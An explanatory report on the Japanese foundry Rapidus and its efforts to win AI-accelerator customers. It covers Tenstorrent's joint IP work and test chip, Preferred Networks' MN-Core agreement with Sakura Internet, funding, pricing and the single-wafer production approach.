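# Rapidus as a maker of AI chips: Tenstorrent, Preferred Networks and other customers

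## What Rapidus offers AI chip designers

Rapidus Corporation is a Japanese company that plans to operate as a foundry, making chips that other companies design. Its first factory, IIM-1, is in Chitose, Hokkaido, where it wants to start volume production at 2nm. The label "2nm" refers to a generation of chip manufacturing and no longer matches any measured dimension. Rapidus is entering late, since TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea already produce at 2nm. The Japanese state backs it heavily, and it hopes to win its first large orders from designers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. A few of these designers, including Tenstorrent, have signed agreements with Rapidus, but as of December 2026 none has publicly placed a volume order.

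### From design to finished chip

Most AI accelerators come from fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. These companies choose a foundry early, because almost everything afterwards depends on it. The foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules, models and data for its process, such as how close together two wires may run, how fast a transistor switches at a given voltage, and how much current it leaks when off. Engineers lay out the chip within those limits, using software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. They also license design IP, ready-made blocks such as processor cores and memory interfaces, to avoid designing everything from scratch.

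One manufacturing process can have several process design kits (PDKs). TSMC issues different kits for different uses and begins volume production with the technically easier products, according to Nikkei reporting relayed in 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). Rapidus has planned two kits for 2nm, which *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a standard kit for cars and robots and a high-performance kit for AI data centres.

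When the design passes its checks, the fabless company hands it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes the masks that carry the circuit pattern and runs a small number of wafers. The designer tests the chips and often has to correct errors and tape out again. Some projects are meant to end at this stage. Their test chips may hold only parts of a future product, to find out whether those parts work on the new process. Volume production requires a separate order and makes commercial sense only if the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough.

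In the last step, packaging, machines cut the wafer into chips, mount them and connect them to external circuits. This is demanding for an AI accelerator because the package may combine several chiplets (small chips made for combining) with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside them. Different companies usually handle design, wafer processing and packaging, and the Government of Japan (2024) says this division is why even a 3nm chip takes nearly two years to go from development to production.

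A company that has designed a chip for TSMC can reuse the abstract description of what the circuit computes at Rapidus, but it must redo the physical layout, which engineers fitted to TSMC's rules, and check timing and power consumption again on the new process. Each licensed block also has to exist in a version for that process, and somebody has to pay for it. The chip then needs new masks and test wafers. A foundry can spare its customers part of this work when they move between its own processes. The June 2026 briefing *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* from Japan's economy ministry (METI) notes that TSMC promises full design compatibility between its future A14 and A13 processes so that customers can reuse their designs. Nothing comparable helps a TSMC customer move to Rapidus. Using Rapidus as a second source for an existing chip therefore means doing much of the physical design twice, and a fabless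 company will want good reasons to do that.

### Origin, ownership and public money

Rapidus began in August 2022 with money from eight large Japanese companies, says Takenaka Harukata, who interviews a METI official in *Japan Bets on Rapidus in Chips Race*. Electronics360's *Japanese foundry Rapidus takes aim at TSMC* (2026) lists them as Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank.

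Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* traces Rapidus's process to the 2nm technology that IBM announced in 2021. Under a partnership signed in December 2022, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer the process and tune it for production. All of that production depends on IIM-1, and Rapidus has no other factory to which it could move a customer's wafers if something went wrong there.

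A funding round in February 2026 made the Japanese state Rapidus's largest shareholder. The state put in ¥100 billion through the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, while 32 private companies put in ¥167.6 billion. Most of the state's shares carry no votes, which leaves it with about 11.5% of the voting power, but it can convert them into a controlling stake if the business deteriorates badly. It also holds a "golden share", with a veto over major decisions. METI's outline of the company's plan, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, explains that the voting stake is small so that managers can decide quickly and so that political or geopolitical considerations interfere as little as possible with winning customers and raising money. The second reason would matter to an overseas chip designer unsure who runs the factory.

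Public funding for Rapidus totalled about ¥2.6 trillion as of 5 June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), which cites the broadcaster NHK. This consists of research and development support, which came to ¥2.354 trillion in April according to Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026), and the state's shareholding, which reached ¥250 billion in June according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). In October the ministry disclosed a plan to buy another ¥400 billion of shares by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), though that money still depends on annual budgets. Japan's three largest banks also plan to lend around ¥2 trillion, with the ministry guaranteeing about 80% of it, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional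 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*. Support on this scale makes the factory less likely to run out of money halfway through a customer's project, but has no bearing on whether the chips will work.

### Speed

Rapidus sells itself mainly on speed. In a conventional chip factory, some steps, such as furnace heating and wet cleaning, process dozens of wafers together, so the first to arrive wait until the batch is full. Wafers also wait for transport between machines. At IIM-1, every wafer-processing step handles one wafer at a time. To move wafers, Rapidus is introducing what it calls a grid transfer system, an idea that Converge Digest traces to warehouse automation.

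Processing wafers one at a time should save time. Wafers wait less in queues, and engineers can change a setting on one wafer, measure the result and apply what they learn to the next, whereas a batch would commit dozens of wafers to the same setting. Rapidus feeds the measurements into AI models that it expects to raise yield sooner. METI says the approach also suits a factory making many different products, as custom AI chips would require. However, a machine that processes one wafer at a time usually finishes fewer per hour than one that processes fifty, so the factory may need more machines for the same output.

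Rapidus CEO Atsuyoshi Koike aims to do work in 15 days that takes other manufacturers up to 50, according to index.vn. A designer waiting on test wafers could then make several rounds of corrections in the time a rival foundry needs for one.

The best evidence so far dates from July 2025, when Rapidus obtained working 2nm transistors 12 days after its first lot of wafers entered the line. The result is real but limited, because a finished chip also needs many layers of wiring on top of its transistors, and the first lot did not have to wait behind customers' wafers. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Koike did not disclose how many functional chips came out. Nobody outside the company has yet seen Rapidus meet its 15-day target on a complete product.

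*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the company had functioning transistors but was having trouble turning them into working SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. SRAM consists of millions of copies of a tiny circuit, and small differences between neighbouring transistors can stop a copy from holding its data, which makes SRAM a demanding early test of any new process. AI accelerators contain a lot of SRAM, so their designers cannot work around the problem.

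METI's expert panel was more positive about Rapidus's plan. It concluded in *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）* that single-wafer processing, the new transport system and the design tools would help yield, and that the company's path to better yield was reasonable. The panel's opinion deserves some weight because it could question Rapidus about details that METI keeps confidential. But it was judging a plan, and as of July 2026 Rapidus had published no yield figure that outsiders could check the plan against.

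### Design help

Rapidus released an early-evaluation PDK in December 2025, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Customers can use an early PDK to explore what the process might do for them, but they need the full release before committing a product to the process.

In July 2026 Rapidus said it was building Cadence's AI agents into its design platform. According to *Rapidus taps Cadence AI agents to speed 2nm chip design* (Wang, 2026), the aim is to shorten development cycles and attract more customers to the 2nm service. Like the single-wafer line, the agents are meant to save time, but earlier in the project. No customer has yet published how much time the agents save on a Rapidus design.

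On 5 October 2026 Rapidus announced Rapidus CORE, short for Collaborative Open Rapid Ecosystem, in a release carried by Design & Reuse, *Rapidus Unveils "Rapidus CORE", New Global Ecosystem Framework*. Its first members are 17 "Design Solution Associates", which will lend customers engineers and expertise. They include Cadence and Synopsys, the Indian engineering firms Infosys, Wipro and HCL, the Japanese printing groups Dai Nippon Printing and Toppan, and several smaller design houses. Their help could be useful to an accelerator start-up with too few layout engineers. None of the 17 became a customer of the factory by joining, and the announcement contains no chip orders.

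Rapidus will add categories for design software and design IP later. For AI chips, the lack of IP may be the more serious gap, because an accelerator needs proven blocks for connecting to memory and to other chips. METI's tasks for fiscal 2026, listed in *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), still include building a library of interfaces between 2nm chips and memory.

### Packaging at the same site

Rapidus also wants to package chips in Chitose, next to the wafer line. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging as a central part of the company's offer, integrated with design, wafer processing and testing. A customer would deal with one supplier, and data from the packaging line could help engineers correct problems in the wafers.

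Rapidus opened a pilot packaging line in April 2026. According to J-Stories, the company claims that using 600mm square panels could make AI chip production more than ten times as efficient as conventional methods. The panels' size and shape support part of this claim. Each panel has about five times the area of a standard 300mm wafer, and the large rectangular pieces that AI packages need waste less space on a square than on a circle. The actual gain in production will depend on how many of those pieces work.

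So far the packaging line is for development. METI's tasks for fiscal 2026 include verifying its manufacturing steps, and Argus Media puts the start of volume packaging in fiscal 2028. Rapidus plans to make its first 2nm wafers for sale in the second half of fiscal 2027. On this schedule, its earliest customers would probably have to send wafers elsewhere for advanced packaging until the single-site service that Rapidus advertises is available.

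### Which customers, and at what price

According to METI's outline, Rapidus plans to serve fabless companies that design custom chips for AI data centres first, then makers of cars, robots and other devices in Japan and abroad. The plan relies on a shortage of advanced chips, which would give designers who cannot get enough wafers from TSMC a reason to consider a newcomer. Rapidus estimated in 2025 that world supply of 2nm chips would fall 10% to 30% short of demand in 2030, and METI noted that other forecasts agreed. However, the ministry's panel wrote that Rapidus did not yet have assured customers.

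That order has reversed since the postponement of December 2026. The standard chips for cars and robots now come first, and the data-centre chips follow in fiscal 2028 or later.

Koike's statements about price are hard to reconcile. Jiji Press' *Rapidus to Sell Advanced Chips at No Higher than TSMC Price* reported that he told a seminar in July 2026 that Rapidus would charge "at the same level as, or a little lower than" TSMC for 2nm. He added that the company could not afford to lose on price. In August he suggested that customers would pay more for speed, comparing his pricing to the extra fare for a Shinkansen, Japan's bullet train, over a local train, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Rapidus’s 2nm Speed Strategy* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to ITmedia.

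The two statements conflict if taken literally, because the same wafer cannot cost both less and more than TSMC's. They would be consistent if Rapidus matched TSMC's prices on ordinary volume orders and charged a premium for urgent work such as prototypes. The August interview did stress short delivery times for prototypes, but this explanation is a guess, as Koike has published no such price list. The August remark does not appear to be a change of mind, because he was already talking about a "Shinkansen fee" by April.

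The actual prices are also unclear. The July reports all used a range of ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per wafer, but they differed on whose price it was. Design & Reuse's *Rapidus to match TSMC on 2-nanometer chip pricing, Japan firm’s president says* gives it as the expected price of TSMC's wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* gives it as the price Rapidus intends to charge. Electronics360 lists about $18,460 for Rapidus and $21,540 for TSMC, which are the two ends of the range in dollars. It also cites rumours of about $30,000 for a TSMC 2nm wafer. If those are right, ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million would undercut TSMC by roughly 30% to 40%. Rapidus responded that the reported figure did not necessarily reflect its actual selling price.

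The cost of each working chip depends on the wafer price and the yield, which is the share of chips on the wafer that work. Suppose two foundries charge the same for a wafer with the same number of chips, but 80% of the chips work at one and 50% at the other. Each working chip from the second costs 60% more. Rapidus could therefore match TSMC's wafer price and still be the more expensive supplier, and chip designers can't rule that out until it publishes its yield or quotes a price per working chip.

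## Tenstorrent: joint design work and a 2nm test chip

Tenstorrent was one of the first chip designers to sign an agreement with Rapidus. In autumn 2025 Koike named it and IBM as his leading prospective customers, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Flags U.S. Firms as Potential Customers* (2025). As of December 2026, Tenstorrent is still a prospective customer. It is supplying a processor design to a Japanese research project that intends to use Rapidus's factory, but it has announced no order for production wafers of its own.

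Tenstorrent, founded in 2016, is based in Toronto. Jim Keller, its chief executive since 2023, earlier helped design processors at Apple, AMD, Tesla and Intel. Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, notes that many in the industry regard him as a legend, so his interest has some value to a foundry that has yet to sell a chip.

Tenstorrent sells AI computers, from Blackhole accelerator cards and desktop workstations up to Galaxy servers, which hold 32 Blackhole chips each and start at $110,000, according to 快科技's *Zen架构之父回应收购传闻* (2026). It also licenses design IP to companies that build their own chips, including Samsung and LG. The designs include Tensix, a core for AI calculations, and Ascalon, a general-purpose processor (CPU) core that executes RISC-V instructions. RISC-V is an open standard that anyone may build a processor to follow, so licensees pay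 for the circuits Tenstorrent designed to make Ascalon fast.

Tenstorrent needs to buy wafers only for its computer business. When it licenses a core, the licensee normally picks the foundry and pays for manufacturing. Nearly everything Tenstorrent has publicly agreed with Rapidus is part of the licensing business.

### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

On 16 November 2023, Rapidus and Tenstorrent announced that they would jointly develop 2nm design IP for AI edge devices. An edge device, such as a robot or a car, runs AI models itself instead of sending data to a data centre. The announcement did not include an order for wafers or specify a chip, quantity or price (Tenstorrent, 2023). Koike later called the agreement an "MOC", presumably a memorandum of cooperation, which usually records what two parties hope to do.

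Jointly developed IP could help Rapidus even without an order, because its library of design blocks is still incomplete. If Ascalon worked on Rapidus's process, later customers could license it, and Tenstorrent would collect the fees. This is probably part of the attraction for both companies, although they did not say who would own or sell the results.

The work gained a specific product on 27 February 2024, when the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), a Japanese public research association, chose Tenstorrent's RISC-V and chiplet IP for a 2nm edge accelerator. Tenstorrent (2024) described the deal as an IP licence and a co-design role. The project is part of a programme run by NEDO, the public agency that also funds much of Rapidus's development.

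Tenstorrent is therefore a supplier in this project, providing technology and engineering to LSTC for LSTC's chip. A 2024 METI project sheet lists Rapidus among LSTC's members. So the demand for this accelerator comes from an association that includes the foundry, with backing from the government that is now the foundry's largest shareholder. This is a sensible way to give a new factory something to make, but it is weak evidence that a company spending its own money would choose Rapidus.

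### Inside the edge accelerator

The accelerator combines several chiplets in one package. LSTC designs the AI chiplet, which handles the neural-network calculations. Tenstorrent and LSTC jointly develop the CPU chiplet around the Ascalon core. The CPU typically runs the operating software, prepares data and sends work to the AI chiplet. Tenstorrent also contributes technology for the peripheral chiplets, which generally hold the connections to memory and other devices.

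Ascalon is a large core for an edge product. It can decode eight instructions at a time and execute them out of order, so it keeps working while a slow instruction waits for data. *Tenstorrent Licenses RISC-V CPU IP to Build 2nm AI Accelerator for Edge* (Shilov, 2024) describes it as a data-centre-grade design with six integer units, two floating-point units and two 256-bit vector units.

Rapidus's part is to make the chiplets at 2nm and package them. Koike called the project a leading example of his design-to-packaging business model.

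Press accounts differ on who designs what. Evertiq's *Rapidus and Tenstorrent to develop edge-AI accelerator* credits Tenstorrent with CPU technology and chiplet IP, and Rapidus with producing the CPUs and accelerators, but does not mention that LSTC has its own AI chiplet. Shilov first reports that Tenstorrent had licensed both CPU and AI processor IP, but later concludes that it apparently did not plan to license its Tensix cores. That conclusion fits the original announcement, in which Tenstorrent's chief CPU architect attributed the AI chiplet to LSTC. It also fits Tenstorrent's June 2026 description of its contribution as the RISC-V CPU chiplet.

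If the project succeeds, Rapidus will have made a Tenstorrent CPU and another company's AI processor. It would still be unclear whether Tenstorrent would trust Rapidus to make the AI chips in Tenstorrent's own servers.

A set of small chips suits a new factory because wafers have random defects, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is *e* raised to the power of −*AD*, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Rapidus has not published its defect density, but at an illustrative half a defect per square centimetre, about 61% of 1 cm² chips would have no defects, compared with only about 5% of 6 cm² chips. This is why a foundry would rather learn on edge chiplets than on the biggest data-centre processors.

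The schedule looks tight. Evertiq gives 2028 as the start of deliveries, but in April 2025 Tenstorrent expected to complete a prototype only around 2027 or 2028, according to a report by the Japanese outlet PC Watch carried in Nenni's *Tenstorent strengthens recruitment of engineers in Japan*. A prototype finished in 2028 would leave little time to correct errors, tape out again and build up production that year. Rapidus's recent postponement concerns chips for AI data centres, so it does not by itself delay Tenstorrent's chip.

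### The validation chip

Tenstorrent planned a smaller step before the full accelerator. At a press event in Tokyo on 17 April 2025, it said it had version 0.5 of Rapidus's process design kit and aimed to tape out within the year. *Tenstorrent aligns with Rapidus for 2nm chip validation, targets year-end tape-out* (Chiang and Wang) describes the purpose as validation, so this would be a test chip, not a product.

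IIM-1 processed its first test lot only in June 2025, so the models in version 0.5 of the kit must have relied on simulation and on wafers from elsewhere, most likely IBM's research line in Albany. Tenstorrent's Ascalon core was also new. The company has offered it for general licensing only since December 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. If a first test chip ran slowly or failed, the engineers would have to work out whether the process, the kit or the core had caused the problem.

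Neither company has publicly reported that the tape-out took place. They also haven't published any measurements, such as clock speed, power consumption or yield, from a Tenstorrent chip made at Rapidus. The headlines in Tenstorrent's newsroom from December 2025 to July 2026 cover servers, workstations and partnerships, but not a 2nm tape-out. Tenstorrent mentioned its work with Rapidus in a June 2026 release but didn't report a tape-out or test result.

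*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Rapidus taped out a 2nm test chip in 2025. That chip was the foundry's own. The working transistors that Rapidus announced in July 2025 also came from its own prototyping, so they are not a substitute for the missing Tenstorrent result.

The lack of an announcement seems more likely to mean a delay, or a result that neither company wanted to publicise, than a success. Tenstorrent had announced the target itself, and Rapidus badly needs to show other designers that an outside design works on its line, so both had reasons to publicise a working chip. Still, foundries and their customers often keep test results confidential, and the validation chip could have come back from the factory without an announcement.

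Other reports from the period do not settle whether Tenstorrent's tape-out took place at the end of 2025. TrendForce wrote in October 2025 that Rapidus would start prototypes of customers' products in 2026. That is consistent with a tape-out at the end of 2025, since wafers are made afterwards, but equally consistent with a missed deadline. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, which the analyst firm Futurum published in August 2026 after a briefing from Rapidus, lists "first customer design starts" among the steps towards production in 2027. This suggests that work on customers' products was then at an early stage, but it does not rule out an earlier test chip.

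The SRAM trouble that Shilov reported in November 2026 would be a serious obstacle for this design. A fast CPU keeps the instructions and data it is using in SRAM caches because fetching them from outside the chip takes far longer. Without working caches, a validation chip could still test small pieces of logic, but it could not show Ascalon running at close to its intended speed.

### Who makes Tenstorrent's own chips

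Tenstorrent does not need Rapidus to stay in business. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made Tenstorrent's first chips. TSMC makes the current Blackhole on a 6nm process, and Tenstorrent designed Blackhole's successor, Quasar, for Samsung's 4nm process, according to Chen in *Tenstorrent in talks with TSMC, Samsung, even Rapidus, for 2nm*. This forum post reproduces an article about Keller's autumn 2025 interview with Nikkei Asia.

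Keller was talking to TSMC, Samsung and Rapidus about 2nm. Fortune (2024) had already reported in December 2024 that Tenstorrent was discussing 2nm with all three. The talks are better read as Tenstorrent comparing suppliers than as a break with Rapidus, though one reader of the forum found them sudden and wondered whether Rapidus had run into difficulties or could not meet Tenstorrent's needs. They also don't show that Tenstorrent has chosen Rapidus for 2nm.

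Chiplets make it easier for Tenstorrent to use several suppliers. It could order a CPU chiplet from one foundry and an AI chiplet from another, then combine them in a package, provided that their connections match. This makes trying Rapidus less risky, because a failure would delay one chiplet but not affect the designs of the others. It also makes Rapidus easier to replace, because Tenstorrent would have to redo the physical design of only that chiplet for another process and could keep the rest of the product.

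Samsung has a stronger position with Tenstorrent than Rapidus does. It is a Tenstorrent shareholder, licenses the company's designs, is the foundry for Quasar, and has a 2nm process in production. Tenstorrent could still place an order with Rapidus in Chitose, but Rapidus would have to offer something that Samsung and TSMC don't, such as faster prototypes or capacity when their fabs are full.

Tenstorrent has other reasons to work with Japan's chip programme. NEDO has contracted it to train advanced chip designers, who spend three months in its Japanese office and then one to two years at its American sites. By June 2026 Tenstorrent was planning to bring up to 200 Japanese engineers into its design teams. In October NEDO picked it for a separate chiplet project with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Tenstorrent can gain staff, public contracts and local contacts from this work without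 buying wafers from Rapidus.

Even a full commitment from Tenstorrent might not fill much of a factory. 快科技 reported in June 2026 that the company was preparing to produce 1,000 Galaxy servers and that customers had already reserved half of them. The servers would need 32,000 Blackhole chips. At 60 working chips per wafer, a plausible number for a large AI chip, that is about 530 wafers, which a large chip factory can start in a day. Tenstorrent's orders may grow quickly, but for now Rapidus would gain more from Tenstorrent's reputation than from the volume of its orders.

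### The machines at ai&

Tenstorrent's biggest installation is in Japan, but it did not result from the Rapidus partnership. On 30 June 2026 Tenstorrent announced that ai&, a Japanese company that runs AI models for businesses, had deployed more than 120 Galaxy systems. Keller named Rapidus among Tenstorrent's Japanese partners in the same announcement, and Rapidus took part in the accompanying event in Tokyo.

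TSMC, not Rapidus, made the accelerators in those machines. The 120 Galaxy systems each contain 32 of Tenstorrent's 6nm Blackhole chips, or 3,840 in total. Rapidus's IIM-1 plant had not begun commercial production in June 2026. Tenstorrent described its 2nm work with Rapidus separately, as a contribution to the national programme under LSTC.

The deployment shows that Tenstorrent can find a large buyer in Japan, although this buyer knows the company unusually well. David Bennett, chief executive and co-founder of ai&, was previously Tenstorrent's chief customer officer and spoke for Tenstorrent when it announced both the 2023 agreement with Rapidus and the LSTC project. More such sales could eventually create demand for a Tenstorrent AI chip made in Japan, but Tenstorrent has not announced one.

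### Takeover talks and new money

Tenstorrent's future as an independent company was unclear for part of 2026. Bloomberg reported in May that Tenstorrent had held takeover talks with companies including Intel and Qualcomm. In June, another report put Qualcomm's possible offer at $8 billion to $10 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*.

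Keller's public answers changed over the summer. In late June he confirmed that he had met the chief executives of both companies and said he wanted to license Tenstorrent's CPU designs to them, but did not comment directly on a sale. By 10 July he was denying the Qualcomm purchase outright (TechNews, *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？*, 2026). In October he told Bloomberg that Tenstorrent had chosen to raise money instead of selling (Dina, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*, 2026). These statements are compatible if his July denial was of a deal rather than of talks.

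A sale could have changed Tenstorrent's relationship with Rapidus considerably. Intel runs its own foundry business and would have had good reason to make Tenstorrent's future chips in its own factories. Qualcomm is fabless, so it would have had no factory to favour, but it would have brought its own suppliers and product plans. Either owner could have kept the LSTC contract but ended any discussion of further work in Chitose.

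The October funding round, led by Trace Capital and Innovation X, raised $1.5 billion and valued Tenstorrent at $6.2 billion including the new money. That implies a valuation of about $4.7 billion before the investment, well below the price Qualcomm was reportedly considering but far above the $2.6 billion valuation of December 2024.

Having raised $1.5 billion, Tenstorrent can better afford to develop a 2nm product, whether or not Rapidus makes the chip. It says it will use the money to deploy Galaxy servers at scale, keep supporting openly available AI models, and improve the CPU and AI designs it licenses (Rojas, 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*). It has not publicly set aside any of the money for production at Rapidus.

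## Preferred Networks, Sakura Internet and Fujitsu: the Japanese customers

Unlike Tenstorrent, Preferred Networks (PFN), an AI company in Tokyo, has publicly named Rapidus as the intended manufacturer of one of its own AI accelerators. It did so in a January 2025 agreement with Rapidus and the data-centre operator Sakura Internet. The agreement includes no production date, quantity or price. Fujitsu, a much larger company, is reportedly considering Rapidus for 1.4nm chips, the generation after 2nm. Rapidus would make them in a factory it has not yet built.

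Koike said after the February 2026 funding round that Rapidus was in discussions with more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, according to an April briefing by METI. But Japanese chip designers ought to be among the easiest to win, because they can get public subsidies for design and some of their customers want chips made in Japan.

### MN-Core processors

Preferred Networks has been developing its MN-Core processors with Kobe University since 2016. According to Asia Business Outlook, co-founder Toru Nishikawa said in an interview that the company wanted to save energy and reduce the risk of being unable to buy enough chips. That supply risk is also an argument for a foundry in Japan.

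Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, plus hardware that assigns work to each unit and selects which data to keep nearby during the calculation. That hardware makes a GPU flexible but takes up space and uses electricity. MN-Core leaves most of these decisions to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Before the calculation starts, the compiler works out where each piece of data should be and when each unit will need it. The chip can then use more of its area for arithmetic and for memory spread among the arithmetic units.

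This works well for neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications in an order known in advance. It works less well for programs with many unpredictable branches. It also requires a good compiler, because a poor one would waste much of the chip. Preferred Networks' compiler accepts models written with PyTorch and JAX, two common AI programming tools, so users don't have to rewrite much of their code.

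TSMC made the first MN-Core at 12nm. Its package holds four dies (separate pieces of silicon), each with 512 matrix arithmetic blocks. The second generation, MN-Core 2, uses a 7nm process, and TSMC makes it too, according to Asia Business Outlook. Preferred Networks (2022) reported that MN-Core 2 delivers three times the first generation's performance per rack and 33% more calculations per watt.

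The next chips, the L series, are for inference, or running models that are already trained. When a language model generates text for a single user, the chip must read most or all of the model's parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word), so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 3.5 terabytes per second, the chip can produce at most 50 tokens per second. Ten times the memory bandwidth would raise that limit to 500.

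The first L-series chip, the L1000, has memory stacked in three dimensions, so many short vertical connections can carry data at once. In *PFN Begins Development of Generative AI Processor MN-Core L1000* (2024), written before the chip existed, Preferred Networks forecast inference up to ten times as fast as on GPUs and other conventional processors. The company planned the L1000 for 2026 at the time, but a later roadmap (Preferred Networks, 2026) puts the launch in 2027.

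Toyota, an investor in Preferred Networks and a founder of Rapidus, is studying the L series for use in robots. The joint research began in June 2026, while the processors were still in development, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN Starts Joint Research with Toyota’s Frontier Research Center* (2026). Toyota's stakes in both companies could help Rapidus, but they don't show who will make the chips.

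### The agreement with Rapidus and Sakura

Preferred Networks, Rapidus and Sakura Internet reached what they call a basic agreement, which SAKURA internet (2025) published on 8 January 2025. It is separate from the 2nm manufacturing deal with Samsung that the press reported in 2024.

The fullest account is Preferred Networks' *PFN, Rapidus and SAKURA internet Reach Basic Agreement toward Japan-Made AI Infrastructure*. Preferred Networks will design a new MN-Core processor, Rapidus will manufacture it, and Sakura will contribute its experience building cloud services for generative AI. The three companies plan to supply the resulting infrastructure to data centres in Japan.

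Like Tenstorrent's 2023 agreement, this one appears to be a statement of intent. No part of the chain has a date, a volume or a published contract, and Rapidus gave no price. Preferred Networks did not name the processor or the process, promising only the "latest manufacturing process", which probably means 2nm.

Sakura's role is the least firm, because the published agreement doesn't commit it to buying any chips or installing them in its own data centres. Saying that Sakura will run the chips as a cloud service therefore oversimplifies the plan. The intended users are data centres "operated by various companies". Even if Preferred Networks finishes the design and Rapidus can make it, somebody still has to agree to buy the machines.

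The three companies had reasons to publicise their agreement so early. On the day of the announcement, Jiji Press reported that the collaboration should help Rapidus expand its customer base, "which is considered weak". For Preferred Networks and Sakura, the announcement was an easy way to support a national project.

The planned chip is for data centres, so Rapidus's postponement of such chips to fiscal 2028 or later probably affects it. The L1000, due in 2027, therefore almost certainly needs a different manufacturer unless its launch slips again. Rapidus's reported trouble with SRAM also matters, because MN-Core depends on memory spread throughout the chip.

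### What Japanese data centres run today

Sakura has built its AI services on Nvidia hardware. In November 2024, two months before the agreement with Rapidus, NVIDIA (2024) named Sakura among six Japanese companies building AI infrastructure with its processors and networking equipment. Customers who rent such machines usually have software tested on Nvidia GPUs. To move them to MN-Core, Sakura would have to offer a lower price or better performance, and the compiler would have to handle their models without much extra work.

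Internet Initiative Japan (IIJ), another data-centre operator, has closer ties to Preferred Networks. In December 2024 the two companies and the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation agreed to set up a joint venture for a cloud service that runs on MN-Core processors, according to Preferred Networks (2024). IIJ (2026) announced that a liquid-cooled AI accelerator system, developed with Preferred Networks and a Japanese research university, would begin full operation at its Shiroi data centre in April 2026. IIJ is therefore a more natural first site for a future MN-Core chip than Sakura. But IIJ's connection is to Preferred Networks, not Rapidus, and TSMC makes the MN-Core chips in use today.

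Two other operators, NTT and SoftBank, are founding shareholders of Rapidus. Both run data centres in Japan and could become large buyers of AI chips made in Chitose. Their shares don't oblige them to buy any, though, and SoftBank is on the same Nvidia list as Sakura.

### The 2nm order at Samsung

Preferred Networks had chosen Samsung for a 2nm chip before it signed with Rapidus. KED Global (2024), citing industry sources, reported in February 2024 that the company would move from TSMC to Samsung for its next generation of AI chips. Samsung Electronics (2024) confirmed on 9 July that it would make 2nm AI accelerators for Preferred Networks and use 2.5D packaging, in which chips sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

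*Samsung wins 2nm AI chip foundry, package order from Japan* (Hwang, 2024) reported that Samsung announced this as an order without giving its size. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry to build 2nm processors with HBM for Japanese AI firm* reported that the South Korean design company Gaonchips would develop the data-centre chip. The Samsung deal had a named process, a packaging method and a design contractor, while the Rapidus agreement six months later had none of these. Samsung also offered to both make and package the chip, a combination that is one of the main things Rapidus hopes to sell.

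It is unclear what remains of the Samsung order or whether Samsung has delivered any chips. Preferred Networks did not present the Rapidus agreement as a replacement for that order, and a company can reasonably use one foundry for its next chip while planning to use another later.

More recent evidence suggests that the next chips may be made in South Korea. On 16 November 2026, SEMIFIVE (2026) announced that it was working with Preferred Networks on the MN-Core L2000 series, another set of inference chips. SEMIFIVE is a South Korean design company. Asia Business Daily's *SemiFive "Mobilint AI Chip 'Eris' Mass-Produced at Samsung Foundry"* reported that Samsung's foundry has made at least three chips based on SEMIFIVE's design platform. Samsung is therefore a plausible manufacturer for the L2000, but SEMIFIVE does not make chips itself, so its involvement does not rule out TSMC or Rapidus.

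| Processor | Process | Manufacturer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN-Core | 12nm | TSMC | In use |
| MN-Core 2 | 7nm | TSMC | In use |
| MN-Core L1000 | Unclear | Unclear | Launch planned for 2027 |
| MN-Core L2000 series | Unclear | Unclear | In development with SEMIFIVE |
| Accelerator in the 2024 Samsung order | 2nm | Samsung | Unclear |
| New model in the Rapidus agreement | Not specified | Rapidus (intended) | No date |

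### Paying for production

Preferred Networks is considering a public share offering. Hsiao (2026), in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO*, explains that manufacturing an AI chip in volume now costs more than designing it. A fabless company has to pay for masks, test wafers, production wafers, memory and packaging months before it sells a finished machine. At the ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per wafer reported for 2nm, 10,000 wafers would cost ¥30 billion to ¥35 billion, excluding memory and packaging.

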